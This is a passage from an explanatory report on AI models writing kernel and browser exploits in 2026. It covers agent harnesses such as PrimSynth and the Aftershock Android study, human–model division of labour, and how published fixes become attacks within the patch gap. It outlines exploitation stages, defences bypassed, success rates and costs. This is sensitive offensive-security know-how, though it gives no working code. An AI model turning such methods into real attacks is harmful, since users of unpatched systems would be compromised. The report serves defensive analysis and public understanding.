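Linux maintainers confirm that many reports of this kind are real. In April, InfoQ (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau as saying that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. That is more than a tenfold increase, but it's unclear how many of the flaws lead to root, because a correct report may describe a crash that an attacker can't use.

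### PrimSynth: a harness that assembles exploits

Probst and colleagues' new harness helped small models find mistakes. PrimSynth, a September 2026 system, applies a much more elaborate harness to the kernel. Wang and colleagues built it to fill the gap they see between general exploitation strategies and exact operations.

PrimSynth divides the work among three agents. The Discovery agent starts from a flaw's CVE number and collects facts about the flaw, such as the affected versions and the faulty code. The Validation agent works out which exploit primitives the flaw could provide and tests them on a virtual machine that it can restart after a crash. The Synthesis agent chains together the primitives that passed. When a step fails, the system uses the error to repair that step instead of starting again. Checking each stage in this way makes it practical to search for a long exploit.

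Wang and colleagues tested the system on 16 known memory flaws of five types. They report that it succeeded in assembling chains 82.4% of the time when a public program that triggers the flaw was available, and 61.3% of the time without one. The process took 72.4 seconds on average.

These rates are hard to compare with the others. The 82.4% counts assembled chains of primitives. It can't be the proportion of flaws that PrimSynth exploited, because no fraction of 16 or fewer flaws rounds to 82.4%. An assembled chain may still not give an attacker root on a machine with its defences on. The 72 seconds is plausible for assembling code from parts that the system has already checked, but it is little guide to how long a complete attack would take.

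### Aftershock: from a public fix to root on a phone

*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, November 2026) uses a much stricter test. Shehada and Qian asked an AI agent to turn fixes that Linux's developers had already published into attacks on Android, which uses a version of the Linux kernel. The attacks start from an ordinary app. Android confines apps more tightly than Linux confines normal user programs, because SELinux and system-call filtering block their access to much of the kernel.

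The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with a limit of $1,250 per flaw. It received the fix, the source code and a virtual Android phone for development. Unlike in ExploitGym, it received no input that triggers the flaw, and the defences were left on. The instructions contained no advice on exploitation, and the agent could not search the web.

The agent had to submit an app, which an automatic checker installed on a fresh virtual phone that the agent couldn't access. To pass, the app had to gain root, switch off SELinux's restrictions and read a secret file. A separate model then confirmed that every exploit that passed had used the assigned flaw.

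Shehada and Qian filtered the flaws in several stages so that the expensive work went only to promising ones.

| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel flaws with CVE numbers, January 2024 to September 2026 | 10,301 |
| In code that an Android app might be able to reach | 1,233 |
| Likely to corrupt or leak memory | 612 |
| Present in an Android release and apparently reachable | 152 |
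| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Turned into a verified escalation to root | 17 |

The agent therefore gained root with 45% of the flaws it could trigger and 11% of those it tried to trigger. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model charges. Including failures and filtering, the study cost $28,770, or $1,692 per working exploit.

The defences that kept apps away from the faulty code were the most effective. Of the 114 flaws that the agent failed to trigger, more than 60% were out of reach because ordinary apps lacked permission, and about 20% were in features that Android's kernel had switched off.

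The defences against later stages were less effective. Shehada and Qian found kernel address randomisation (KASLR) easy to bypass on both the virtual phones and the Pixels, as Project Zero's work on Arm processors would suggest. Control-flow integrity was active, but most of the exploits avoided it by changing data, usually the kernel's record of a process's rights. Only one redirected a function call, and it chose a destination that control-flow integrity allows. Several exploits switched off SELinux partway through, then used debugging information that SELinux had been hiding to complete the attack.

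The agent could trigger another 21 flaws but not turn them into verified exploits. It ran out of budget on 16 of them, including two where it had already gained root during development, and concluded that the other five offered no way to root. Many of the unfinished exploits worked only with debugging aids that a real app wouldn't have, such as a way to pause the kernel at the right moment in a race. A larger budget would probably have produced some more exploits, so 17 is a minimum.

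Most of the exploits that a model wrote were reliable. Shehada and Qian ran each of the 17 ten times on fresh virtual phones, and 15 worked at least eight times. The other two, which worked three times and once, depended on timing that the agent could not control well. They then had the agent adapt nine of the exploits to real Google Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones running older, unpatched software. The agent succeeded in 12 of 14 trials, and each of the nine exploits worked on at least one phone.

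The 17 flaws included CVE-2026-43284, one of the two that make up Dirty Frag. Kim had written that neither was enough for a reliable attack on its own, but the agent's Android exploit for CVE-2026-43284 worked in at least eight runs out of ten.

Memorisation may explain part of the result. People had already published exploits for ten of the 38 flaws that the agent could trigger, and it succeeded with seven of those. It succeeded with ten of the other 28:

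7 ÷ 10 = 70%

10 ÷ 28 = 36%

The model may have seen some of the published exploits in training, though human exploit writers may also have picked the easier flaws. Either way, the ten successes without a known public exploit are stronger evidence of skill. Shehada and Qian also identify five strategies and techniques in the exploits that they had not seen in earlier work. In one, an exploit timed a system call to detect whether it had won a race condition, because Android hides the kernel log from apps.

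### Beyond Linux

Most of the detailed evidence concerns Linux, whose source code is public. IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel* reports that the Anthropic team behind the October attack chains also found local privilege escalations in FreeBSD and OpenBSD, and more in Linux.

Two of the October attacks on other systems were not privilege escalations. The Windows attack crashed a server with a few network packets and could keep it down if repeated, but according to Mynavi News it could not run the attacker's code or steal data. In the Android attack, a thief holding a locked phone could connect to it by USB and copy photos and other data. This bypasses the lock screen, whereas an exploit in the Aftershock study starts from an app that is already running.

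In early December, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) described a macOS flaw that could let a local user take ownership of files belonging to others. The same work found flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. All of these are logic errors, which fuzzers usually miss. In a related test on 21 old logic errors in other software, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reading the source code and none when it had to use a fuzzer. The test measured only discovery, so it doesn't show how often such flaws lead to root.

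### Root over the network

In April, Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the Linux flaws it could trigger over a network. By October, Anthropic had a working remote exploit for Linux. Its research model used CVE-2026-98432, a race condition in how the kernel handles incoming connections. Two processor cores can work on the same connection at once, and one may free memory that the other is still reading. IT-Administrator reports that the model wrote the exploit after one initial instruction. In the demonstration, the exploit sent crafted connection requests to a server and ran commands there as root, without a password or any action by a user.

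The 53 minutes cited in many reports is how long the finished attack took to run, and excludes the time the model spent writing the exploit. *ИИ Claude взломал ядро Linux за 53 минуты* (2026; "Claude AI hacked the Linux kernel in 53 minutes") breaks this down into about 48 minutes to defeat KASLR and five more to take control and run a command.

The 48 minutes also show the limits of KASLR against remote attackers. They usually have few chances to learn a secret address, but this flaw gave them as many as they wanted. When the attacker loses the race, only the connection attempt fails and the server keeps running, so the exploit could try again until a reply happened to contain a kernel address. KASLR accounted for most of the attack's running time but didn't stop it. It would be a much stronger defence against a flaw that crashes the machine after a failed attempt.

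That race led experts to disagree about how serious the flaw was. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux, gave it 5.9, reasoning that the race is hard to win. IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke* reports that Red Hat's advisory nevertheless classes the flaw as critical. The higher rating looks more accurate now that an exploit has won the race by retrying for less than an hour.

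Anthropic demonstrated the attack only on servers that accept connections through Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes. The flaw is in ordinary connection handling, so servers without Multipath TCP are also vulnerable, and the most likely result there is a crash or corrupted memory, according to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*. Programs written in the Go language use Multipath TCP by default, according to LWN's *Remote code execution on Linux systems with multipath TCP*, so some administrators may have it on without knowing. Linux's developers fixed the flaw on 5 October, three weeks before Anthropic's report, and by the end of the month nobody had reported a real attack.

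A better model may not be the only cause of the large change from April to October. Anthropic's team worked on the October attacks for several months, compared with about one month before the April report, and the flaw the model found tolerated failed attempts unusually well. One exploit is also too little evidence to judge how often the model would succeed against other remote flaws. IT-Administrator reports that the team found further flaws in Linux's networking code that could let a remote attacker run code, but Anthropic described a complete attack only for CVE-2026-98432.

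The attacker starts with no account and no program running on the server, so the result is not a local privilege escalation. As with the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, the kernel processed the hostile packets. An ordinary user can run programs, make system calls and arrange the kernel's memory from inside, but a remote attacker can only send packets and read the replies. The 53 minutes therefore can't be compared with the 14.3 hours in the Aftershock study, the time an agent took to develop a local exploit.

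## How much of the work do people still do?

People and models built most of these attacks together. An attack involves choosing a target, finding flaws in it, deciding which ones to combine, building each stage, getting past dead ends and checking that the result is real. People chose the target in all the main cases, and models did most of the building. Who did the rest varied, but people generally did more of it when the target was well defended.

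Models already make some of the smaller choices about where to look. When Carlini and colleagues searched a program, Claude first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest-rated ones.

### One FreeBSD flaw, two models

In spring 2026, two Claude models exploited CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that gives an outsider root over the network. They had very different amounts of help, so the two cases are close to a controlled comparison.

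FreeBSD published its advisory on 26 March. Three days later, Calif gave it to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked for a vulnerable test machine, then an exploit. According to Calif's *MAD Bugs*, Claude delivered a working exploit in about eight hours. Claude was active for about four of those hours, and the researcher was away from the keyboard for much of the day.

Calif published all 44 prompts from the session, and few of them contain technical advice. In one, the user pointed out that FreeBSD doesn't randomise kernel addresses. In another, the user directed Claude to a different exploit, already on the machine, that had solved one of the later stages. In several, the user rejected solutions that would not have counted as a real attack, such as one that needed access an outsider wouldn't have. The last 14 prompts are mostly about the write-up and tidying the finished exploit.

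Mythos Preview had a bigger job, because it also had to find the flaw. Anthropic asked it to look for flaws in FreeBSD and write exploits, so that the team could report the most serious flaws. After going through hundreds of files over several hours, the model produced a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues say that no human took part after the initial request.

The newer model therefore did more with less help, though the comparison has gaps. Calif's prompts show that Opus 4.6 got help, but not that it needed all of it. Carlini and colleagues write that it "required" human guidance, which the prompts don't establish, since neither account describes Opus 4.6 working on this flaw alone. Anthropic also gives no success rate for repeated attempts by Mythos Preview. However, Mythos Preview also did better on ExploitGym, where it exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6.

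FreeBSD was also an easy target. Calif acknowledges that a modern Linux kernel would have been harder to exploit, and one reader commented that the exploit was equivalent to work from the 1990s.

### What people added on harder problems

Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* describes a flaw that Claude found in nginx, a popular web server. Claude also supplied an input that crashed the server. Three researchers then worked with Claude in separate sessions to see whether an attacker could do more than crash it.

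Claude's first exploit let an attacker write files of their choice to the server, but it worked only on servers with an unusual combination of settings. Left to itself, Claude pursued the most powerful attack and accepted the conditions it required. The researchers suggested a less powerful attack that copied files already on the server, which needed fewer of those settings. Later they asked whether one requirement of the first exploit was necessary, and Claude found a way around it. Claude could test these ideas faster than the researchers could, but it hadn't come up with them.

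Two of the researchers asked separate Claude sessions the same question. One session answered that the attack was impossible, and the other wrote a working exploit on its first try. The researchers also caught a false claim in the draft write-up that the exploit never crashed the server. When they made Claude test all 16 possible memory alignments, two crashed it.

A new defence can also require human help. Calif's *First public kernel memory corruption* describes an exploit, built with Mythos Preview, that escalates from an ordinary macOS account to root on Apple's M5 chip. Apple spent five years developing the chip's hardware defence against memory errors, Memory Integrity Enforcement. Calif's team had the two flaws on 25 April and a working exploit by 1 May. The model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but the team says human expertise helped get past the new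 defence. Calif withheld the details until Apple had fixed the flaws, so its post doesn't show how much of the bypass was the model's work.

In Calif's attack on Chrome, the researchers and the models helped each other. The team asked Gemini for a shortlist of flaws that looked exploitable, then discussed each candidate with it. Calif considers the choice of what information to give the model decisive in finding the flaws. Claude and Codex then arranged memory, a fragile step, with very little guidance. Claude got stuck moving the exploit from a test program into the real browser, and one short hint from a researcher solved the problem immediately. At another point the researchers were stuck, and Claude suggested a theorem about rounding errors that let them recover exact values from memory.

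Hacktron's April exploit needed the most supervision. In the post *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, Hacktron researcher Mohan Pedhapati explains that when Claude got stuck on something unfamiliar, the only way forward was to stop, learn that part of the problem and then guide the model through it. Pedhapati also chose the second of the two flaws. The post's description of the job as "purely operational" (noticing when Claude was going in circles, ending hopeless sessions and suggesting better targets) therefore understates it. Pedhapati had previously compromised 20 widely used applications built on Chrome's code, and someone without that background might not have recognised a dead end.

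Most of the trouble had gone by July. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra usually checked its assumptions against the source code before relying on them. Hacktron reports that the main agent ran out of room for its working notes 33 times and had to compress them, by about 93% on average, but never lost track of its task. Pedhapati still expects that "the judgment stays human".

The table sorts the main cases by who did each job.

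| Target and model | Found the flaws | Chose what to combine | Built the exploit | Got past dead ends | Checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 138, Claude Opus 4.6 | Already public | Both | Model | People | People |
| nginx, Claude | Model | Single flaw | Model | Mostly people | People |
| Chrome on Windows, several models | Both | Mostly people | Both | Both | People |
| macOS on M5, Mythos Preview | Both | Not reported | Both | Mostly people | Not reported |
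| Chrome Beta, GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly model | People | Mostly model | Not reported | People |
| FreeBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | Already public | Single flaw | Model | Both | Both |
| Chrome 149, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Already public | Model | Model | Mostly model | Mostly model |
| Android, GPT-5.6 Sol | Already public | Assigned by researchers | Model | Model | Automatic checker |
| FreeBSD, Mythos Preview | Model | Single flaw | Model | Model | Model, then people |

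### What outsiders can check

XBOW and Anthropic describe very different levels of human involvement. XBOW's team stressed how much human expertise its Chrome Beta chain had taken. According to Playtech, the researchers chose the targets, decided which flaws to combine, supplied context and checked the model's conclusions. Anthropic describes models that work alone after a short prompt.

Anthropic's April account is closer to XBOW's than it sounds. Anthropic makes its firmest claims of autonomy about finding flaws, exploiting single flaws such as the one in FreeBSD, and building Linux exploits from a list of known flaws. In its browser work, researchers helped combine separate pieces into one attack, as XBOW's researchers did. Anthropic's October account does conflict with XBOW's, because Anthropic says the model combined four Chrome flaws with little human help. That model was newer and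 unreleased, so both accounts could be true.

Outsiders can confirm that these attacks worked more easily than they can confirm who did the work. Google's reward to XBOW is good evidence that the chain worked, but it doesn't show how much the model did and how much the researchers did. Neither does FreeBSD's advisory, which credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Anthropic's hashes will prove only that the company held certain files in April. Calif's list of prompts is much more useful, because anyone can read it and judge how much help each prompt gave.

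Benchmarks are another check, since nobody helps the model during a run. In the main ExploitBench runs, Mythos Preview succeeded 18 times without even an automatic reminder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* attributes a total of 21 successes to runs with "occasional human hints", but Lee and Brumley describe the reminders in those runs as automatic, and the reminders contained no technical advice. The check isn't fully independent, though, because Anthropic ran its own models.

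### Is it the model or the system around it?

Some sceptics accept that the results are real but doubt that they depend on a special model. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the valuable part is the system that chooses where to look and checks the answers. Fort works at AISLE, which runs such a system and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, just as Anthropic has one in the opposite conclusion.

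Fort gave the faulty FreeBSD function to eight small or cheap models, told them that it handled data from the network, and asked for a security assessment. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, found the flaw in a single reply without tools. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD. One small open model worked out the whole problem, while another, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the code secure.

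An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, replies that the models received the right piece of code, a description of the flaw and hints. Fort says the FreeBSD prompt didn't describe the flaw but did reveal that an attacker controls the length of the incoming data, which is a strong hint. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had to find the vulnerable function among hundreds of files.

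A reader found a more damaging problem when one of the small models, given the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six found the real flaw every time, but only one consistently recognised that the repaired code was safe, and three got it wrong every time.

This matters because most code is safe. Suppose a kernel has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also wrongly flags one safe function in ten would produce:

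10 real reports + 999 false ones = 1,009 reports

Fewer than 1% would be real. Fort's test may overstate the problem because repaired code, unlike ordinary safe code, looks almost the same as the faulty version. Fort accepts that a system has to filter out such errors, and treats this as a further argument that the system matters more than the model. For memory errors, a sanitizer is already a very good filter.

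AISLE has better evidence than the small-model tests. In comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort distinguished these "toy experiments" from AISLE's record on real software, which includes 15 catalogued flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE says its claims rest on public advisories, so outsiders can check them. The record is good evidence that finding serious flaws doesn't require Mythos Preview. It doesn't show that small models are enough, since AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's. Credit for finding a flaw also doesn't mean that anyone exploited it.

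Niels Provos makes a similar argument on the blog of APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. He tested a harness called IronCurtain on faulty OpenBSD code that he had added in 1998. In IronCurtain, one agent decides which specialist agent to run next, and all of them record their work in a shared journal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harness identified the flaw but didn't confirm it by running the code. Provos then confirmed it with Opus 4.6 and some manual steering.

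Provos had pointed the harness at code already known to be faulty, so that test wasn't a blind search. In a later test, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 used the same harness to find an unknown flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years. Provos needed a stronger model and human guidance to establish how serious the flaw was, and didn't complete an exploit. A smaller model couldn't run the harness, and Provos concedes that the harness needs a model of at least a certain quality.

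These arguments hold up for finding flaws but not for exploiting them. ExploitBench gave every model the same simple harness, so the harness can't explain why Mythos Preview managed to run its own code by exploiting nearly half of the flaws and GPT-5.5 managed it with none. Fort's small models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none thought of Mythos Preview's method for getting around a limit on the size of the attack. Some proposed alternatives, which Fort didn't test. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that AISLE's report and another sceptical one both leave open the possibility that Mythos is better at building usable exploits.

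### Can a novice now match an expert?

On some targets, people apparently do little of the work. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw that would let an outsider run code, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt* lists a working exploit for a version of the mail server qmail that took one prompt and 101 minutes. But Anthropic's engineers are not typical novices, they had a harness that experts had designed, and Anthropic doesn't say which programs they attacked or how often they failed.

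The novices in the harder cases worked with experts. Quang Luong found all the flaws in Calif's Chrome chain with virtually no background in browser research, but was on a team that knew how to exploit software. The STAR Labs intern was new to the Linux kernel but still had to choose how to get root access. Pedhapati expects a highly capable team to gain far more from a model like Mythos than an unskilled attacker would.

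The scarce skills are mostly forms of judgement. Calif's nginx researchers knew which conditions a real server was unlikely to meet, and its macOS researchers knew how to approach a defence with no published bypass. Others had to notice when a model was mistaken or had misled them. During Hacktron's April experiment, Claude once opened Calculator by switching on a setting that let the page start programs directly. A novice seeing this might have thought the exploit was finished.

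Some of this judgement can go into software. In the Android study, an automatic checker decided whether the agent had succeeded, so the person running it didn't need to know how to spot a false success. An expert has to build such a checker only once. Models are also getting better at judging their own findings. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. A good harness therefore brings a novice much closer to an expert than a chat window alone does, at least for the kinds of attack that the harness's designers anticipated.

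## How quickly does a published fix become an attack?

Hacktron's July exploit and the Android attacks in the Aftershock study both began with a model reading fixes that developers had already published. Attackers can still exploit a fixed flaw on any machine that hasn't received the fix. Security researchers call the time between a fix becoming visible and users receiving it the patch gap.

Attackers used to need weeks to turn a published fix into an attack, but in 2026 AI models did similar work in hours. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

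### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A fix usually changes the faulty code and little else, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the mistake was. If the new version checks the length of a message before copying it, the old version probably didn't, and an attacker knows to try a message that is too long. Developers often add a regression test, a small program that checks whether the flaw has come back. Running the test on the old version may trigger the flaw, so the attacker doesn't have to work out how.

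Open-source projects such as Firefox develop their code in public, so anyone can see a fix as soon as a developer adds it. Users get it later because the project must first test it alongside other changes and build a release. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley considers several days of testing unavoidable, and that some users then delay installing the update.

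Mozilla tries to make its security fixes hard to spot. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that Mozilla labels them as ordinary improvements in the public code. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that the matching bug reports stay private until most users have updated. Mozilla has also gone back to withholding regression tests until the fix ships. But the changed code is still public, so a model can read all of it.

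In Anthropic's June test, Mythos Preview built eight exploits from 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. It needed just under an hour for the first exploit and about 12 hours for all eight. Half of the 18 fixes had been public for at least 19 days before users received them. An attacker working that fast would have had the first exploit 18 days before the corrected Firefox came out.

Xiao and colleagues made the task easier than a real attack by telling the model which changes were security fixes and by running the exploits against the engine alone, without the browser's process sandbox.

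### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox

Epoch AI's experiment, published at the end of October 2026, had neither simplification. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) set out to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

For each version of Firefox, the model received the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of its release. Its first instruction was to look for fixes that were not yet in the released browser. It then worked without help, so it had to recognise the security fixes among ordinary changes and choose which flaws to use. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. Such a page could steal saved passwords or login cookies.

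GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from Firefox 156.0 to 158.0.1. The fastest success took 12 hours, and the limit for each attempt was 48 hours. A successful attack cost about $1,000 per version, but Epoch's total spending on Firefox exceeded $100,000. The successful attacks account for only a small part of that:

6 × $1,000 = $6,000

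The rest went on preliminary tests and on building a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 is therefore the price of an attack once the set-up works, and a newcomer would probably spend more. They might not need all of Epoch's preparation, though, because Epoch had to recreate what was public on past dates, while a real attacker can read today's code.

### Reading fixes or combining flaws?

In one attempt, GLM-5.3 found a forthcoming fix for a memory error and used the flaw to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other defences kept the model from reaching the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that weren't working and added further stages until visiting the page was enough to reach the file.

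Published fixes alone were not enough to attack the most recent versions. Every successful attack on them also used an unpublished flaw, which KIberblick reports the model found again by itself in every attempt. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report, says this flaw provided the way out of the isolated renderer process. It also says all six attacks relied on the flaw, while Ament and colleagues say this only of attacks on the most recent versions.

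Several of the six successes shared the same escape, so they are not six independent results. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. KIberblick quotes the researchers' guess that the fix makes similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult", but it is not known whether they would work on Firefox 159.

The experiment is evidence of two skills, since the model got its first stage by reading fixes and its second by finding a new flaw. The second skill is more worrying for Mozilla, which can't counter it by being more careful about what it publishes. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a session in which GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Without needing a published fix, it combined them into an attack that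 also read files from the visitor's computer.

A published fix still helps an attacker locate the flaw, and Mozilla now publishes many fixes. Antipov reports that since February, Firefox's developers have shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, largely because of AI-assisted searching. Firefox 159 alone fixed 167 flaws, 13 of them sandbox escapes, according to Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité*. Part of the increase comes from Mozilla now listing each internally found memory flaw separately. Even so, an attacker reading the public code before such a release might find flaws for both compromising the renderer and escaping the sandbox.

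Mozilla plans to publish fixes for different layers of defence at different times, so that the public code exposes only one stage of an attack at a time, but it has not set a date. This would stop an attacker who can only read fixes. It would do less against a model that can find the missing stage itself, as GLM-5.3 did, unless unpublished escapes become rare. They may not be rare yet. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model restricted to security specialists, found 81 previously unknown critical flaws in Firefox after several earlier generations of models had searched the same code.

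### The failure against Chrome

Epoch spent around $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome and got no comparable attack. It spent about as much on Firefox, so a smaller budget can't explain the difference. This is reasonable evidence that Chrome was the harder target for this model and set-up. Ament and colleagues don't treat it as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed.

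The model's other results suggest it can handle the first part of an attack on Chrome. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known Chrome flaws into an exploit in eight hours. The work cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

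Epoch's task was harder than either of these. The model had to find the useful fixes itself, attack an up-to-date browser and reach a file, which normally means getting past the process sandbox. The sandbox was the most likely obstacle. In Firefox, the model got past it with one unpublished escape. Anthropic's unreleased research model found 13 escapes in Chrome in 2026, so GLM-5.3 may just not have found one, and a single escape could have been enough for it to succeed.

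### Recovering a fix from closed software

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, but it does publish each corrected program file, so an attacker can compare the old file with the new one. Both are in machine code, which lacks the names and structure that help people follow source code. Decompilers turn machine code into something more readable, but the result is incomplete.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether models could turn this material into attacks. They chose 21 local privilege escalation flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. A model received the files from before and after the fix, a partial reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's short public notice. It then had to get from an ordinary account on a virtual machine to SYSTEM, the Windows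 account with full control.

Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, the first after 31 minutes. It turned eight into complete escalations, which took 18 hours according to SecurityWeek and cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws and came close to one escalation, but no model other than Mythos Preview completed one. In the summer of 2026, many models could recover a flaw from a closed-source Windows fix, but few could turn it into a complete escalation. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on this task, but expect them to improve at it.

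The results also cast doubt on Microsoft's ratings of how likely a flaw is to be exploited, which administrators use to decide which updates are urgent. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and gained SYSTEM privileges through one rated "unlikely".

Closed source gives Microsoft one advantage over Mozilla. Microsoft's fixes become visible only when the update is available, so an administrator who installs it immediately faces little risk from anyone studying it. Firefox fixes are public for some days before the update is available, so users can't avoid the risk by updating promptly.

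### Software that gets its fixes late

Many desktop applications are web pages running in their own copy of Chromium. Developers often build them with Electron, a framework that packages the browser with the application. When Google updates Chrome, each copy stays unchanged until the application's maker ships a new version.

Hacktron checked five such applications in April 2026, when the latest Chrome was version 147. Claude Desktop contained version 146, Notion 144, the code editor Cursor 142, Discord 138 and Slack 132, which was 15 major versions behind. Hacktron published research on the same delays in 2022 and writes that nothing has changed since.

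An attacker who targets one of these applications can choose from every flaw that Google has fixed since the bundled version came out. Those flaws include sandbox escapes, whereas Epoch's attacks on the latest Firefox versions needed an unpublished escape. The attacker still has to get hostile content into the application, which is harder than luring someone to a web page. Faster Chrome releases don't help users of these applications unless the application makers also release updates faster.

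Linux fixes pass through a similar chain of suppliers. The kernel's developers publish a fix, and each distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat's, has to adapt it to the kernel version it ships, test it and release it. Administrators then usually have to restart the machine. That delay may be why CentOS 9 still seemed to contain the STAR Labs intern's flaw after Linux's developers had fixed it.

Models can already exploit many of these old flaws. Mythos Preview gained root with more than half of the 40 known kernel flaws it selected, and GPT-6 Cyber has since gone much further. Clubic reports that it wrote working root exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown:

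948 − 588 = 360 exploits for known flaws

GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits in total with the same tool. OpenAI has sent the kernel's developers 304 critical reports with proposed fixes. As those fixes become public, distributions will have to deliver them while attackers study the same changes.

Thomas notes in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that people who installed Firefox through their Linux distribution have to update it the same way, so they may not receive a new version on the day Mozilla releases it.

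### Weekly releases and slower updates

Google and Mozilla both sped up their browser releases in 2026. Google announced in March that Chrome would move to a new major version every two weeks, TechSpot reports. Mozilla had been releasing a major version of Firefox every four weeks, with one scheduled smaller update in between. Meehan (2026) announced smaller updates in each of the other three weeks in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*. Major versions moved to a two-week cycle from 1 September, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). Ament and colleagues report that both browsers now ship updates every week. The six Firefox versions in their study covered 40 days, so each was current for just under seven days on average.

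Weekly releases shorten users' exposure considerably but don't eliminate it. If Mozilla publishes a fix just after a release and ships it a week later, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to turn it into an attack has five to six and a half days to use it. With the earlier median gap of 19 days, the same attacker would have had 17 to 18.5 days. Some fixes also miss the weekly update, because Meehan's plan lets Mozilla's release managers decide whether to ship one and keeps the old quality standards for what goes in.

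The table compares how long models took to build attacks with how long fixes take to reach users. The attack times exclude finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

| Target | Model | Time to build the attack | Delay in the fix reaching users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine, early 2026 | Mythos Preview | Under 1 hour for the first, about 12 hours for eight | Median of 19 days before release |
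| Firefox, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 12 to 48 hours | About a week between releases |
| Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | 18 hours for eight | 11 days until a forced restart |
| Android kernel | GPT-5.6 Sol | Median of 14.3 hours | Often weeks or months |
| Chrome inside Discord | Claude Opus 4.6, with human help | 1 week | Nine major versions behind |

The Windows delay is for Autopatch, Microsoft's service for automatically updating an organisation's computers. Xiao and colleagues consider it one of the faster arrangements. Autopatch takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. Organisations generally take many weeks or months to fix a flaw. A hospital or factory may be able to update some equipment only during fixed maintenance periods. Epoch's researchers are especially concerned about router software and phone operating systems.

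Real attackers already move at similar speeds. Digital Today reports that in 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it became public. They exploited a flaw in Marimo, another software tool, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Neither flaw was in a browser or a kernel, and attackers don't need AI to move that fast on an easy target. If an organisation installs updates after 11 days, either attack would have come more than ten days before its update.

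## Who can use a model that does this?

In April 2026, the only model known to build sophisticated exploits on its own belonged to Anthropic, which decided who could use it. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills that Epoch AI later used to attack Firefox.

### From a restricted model to a public one

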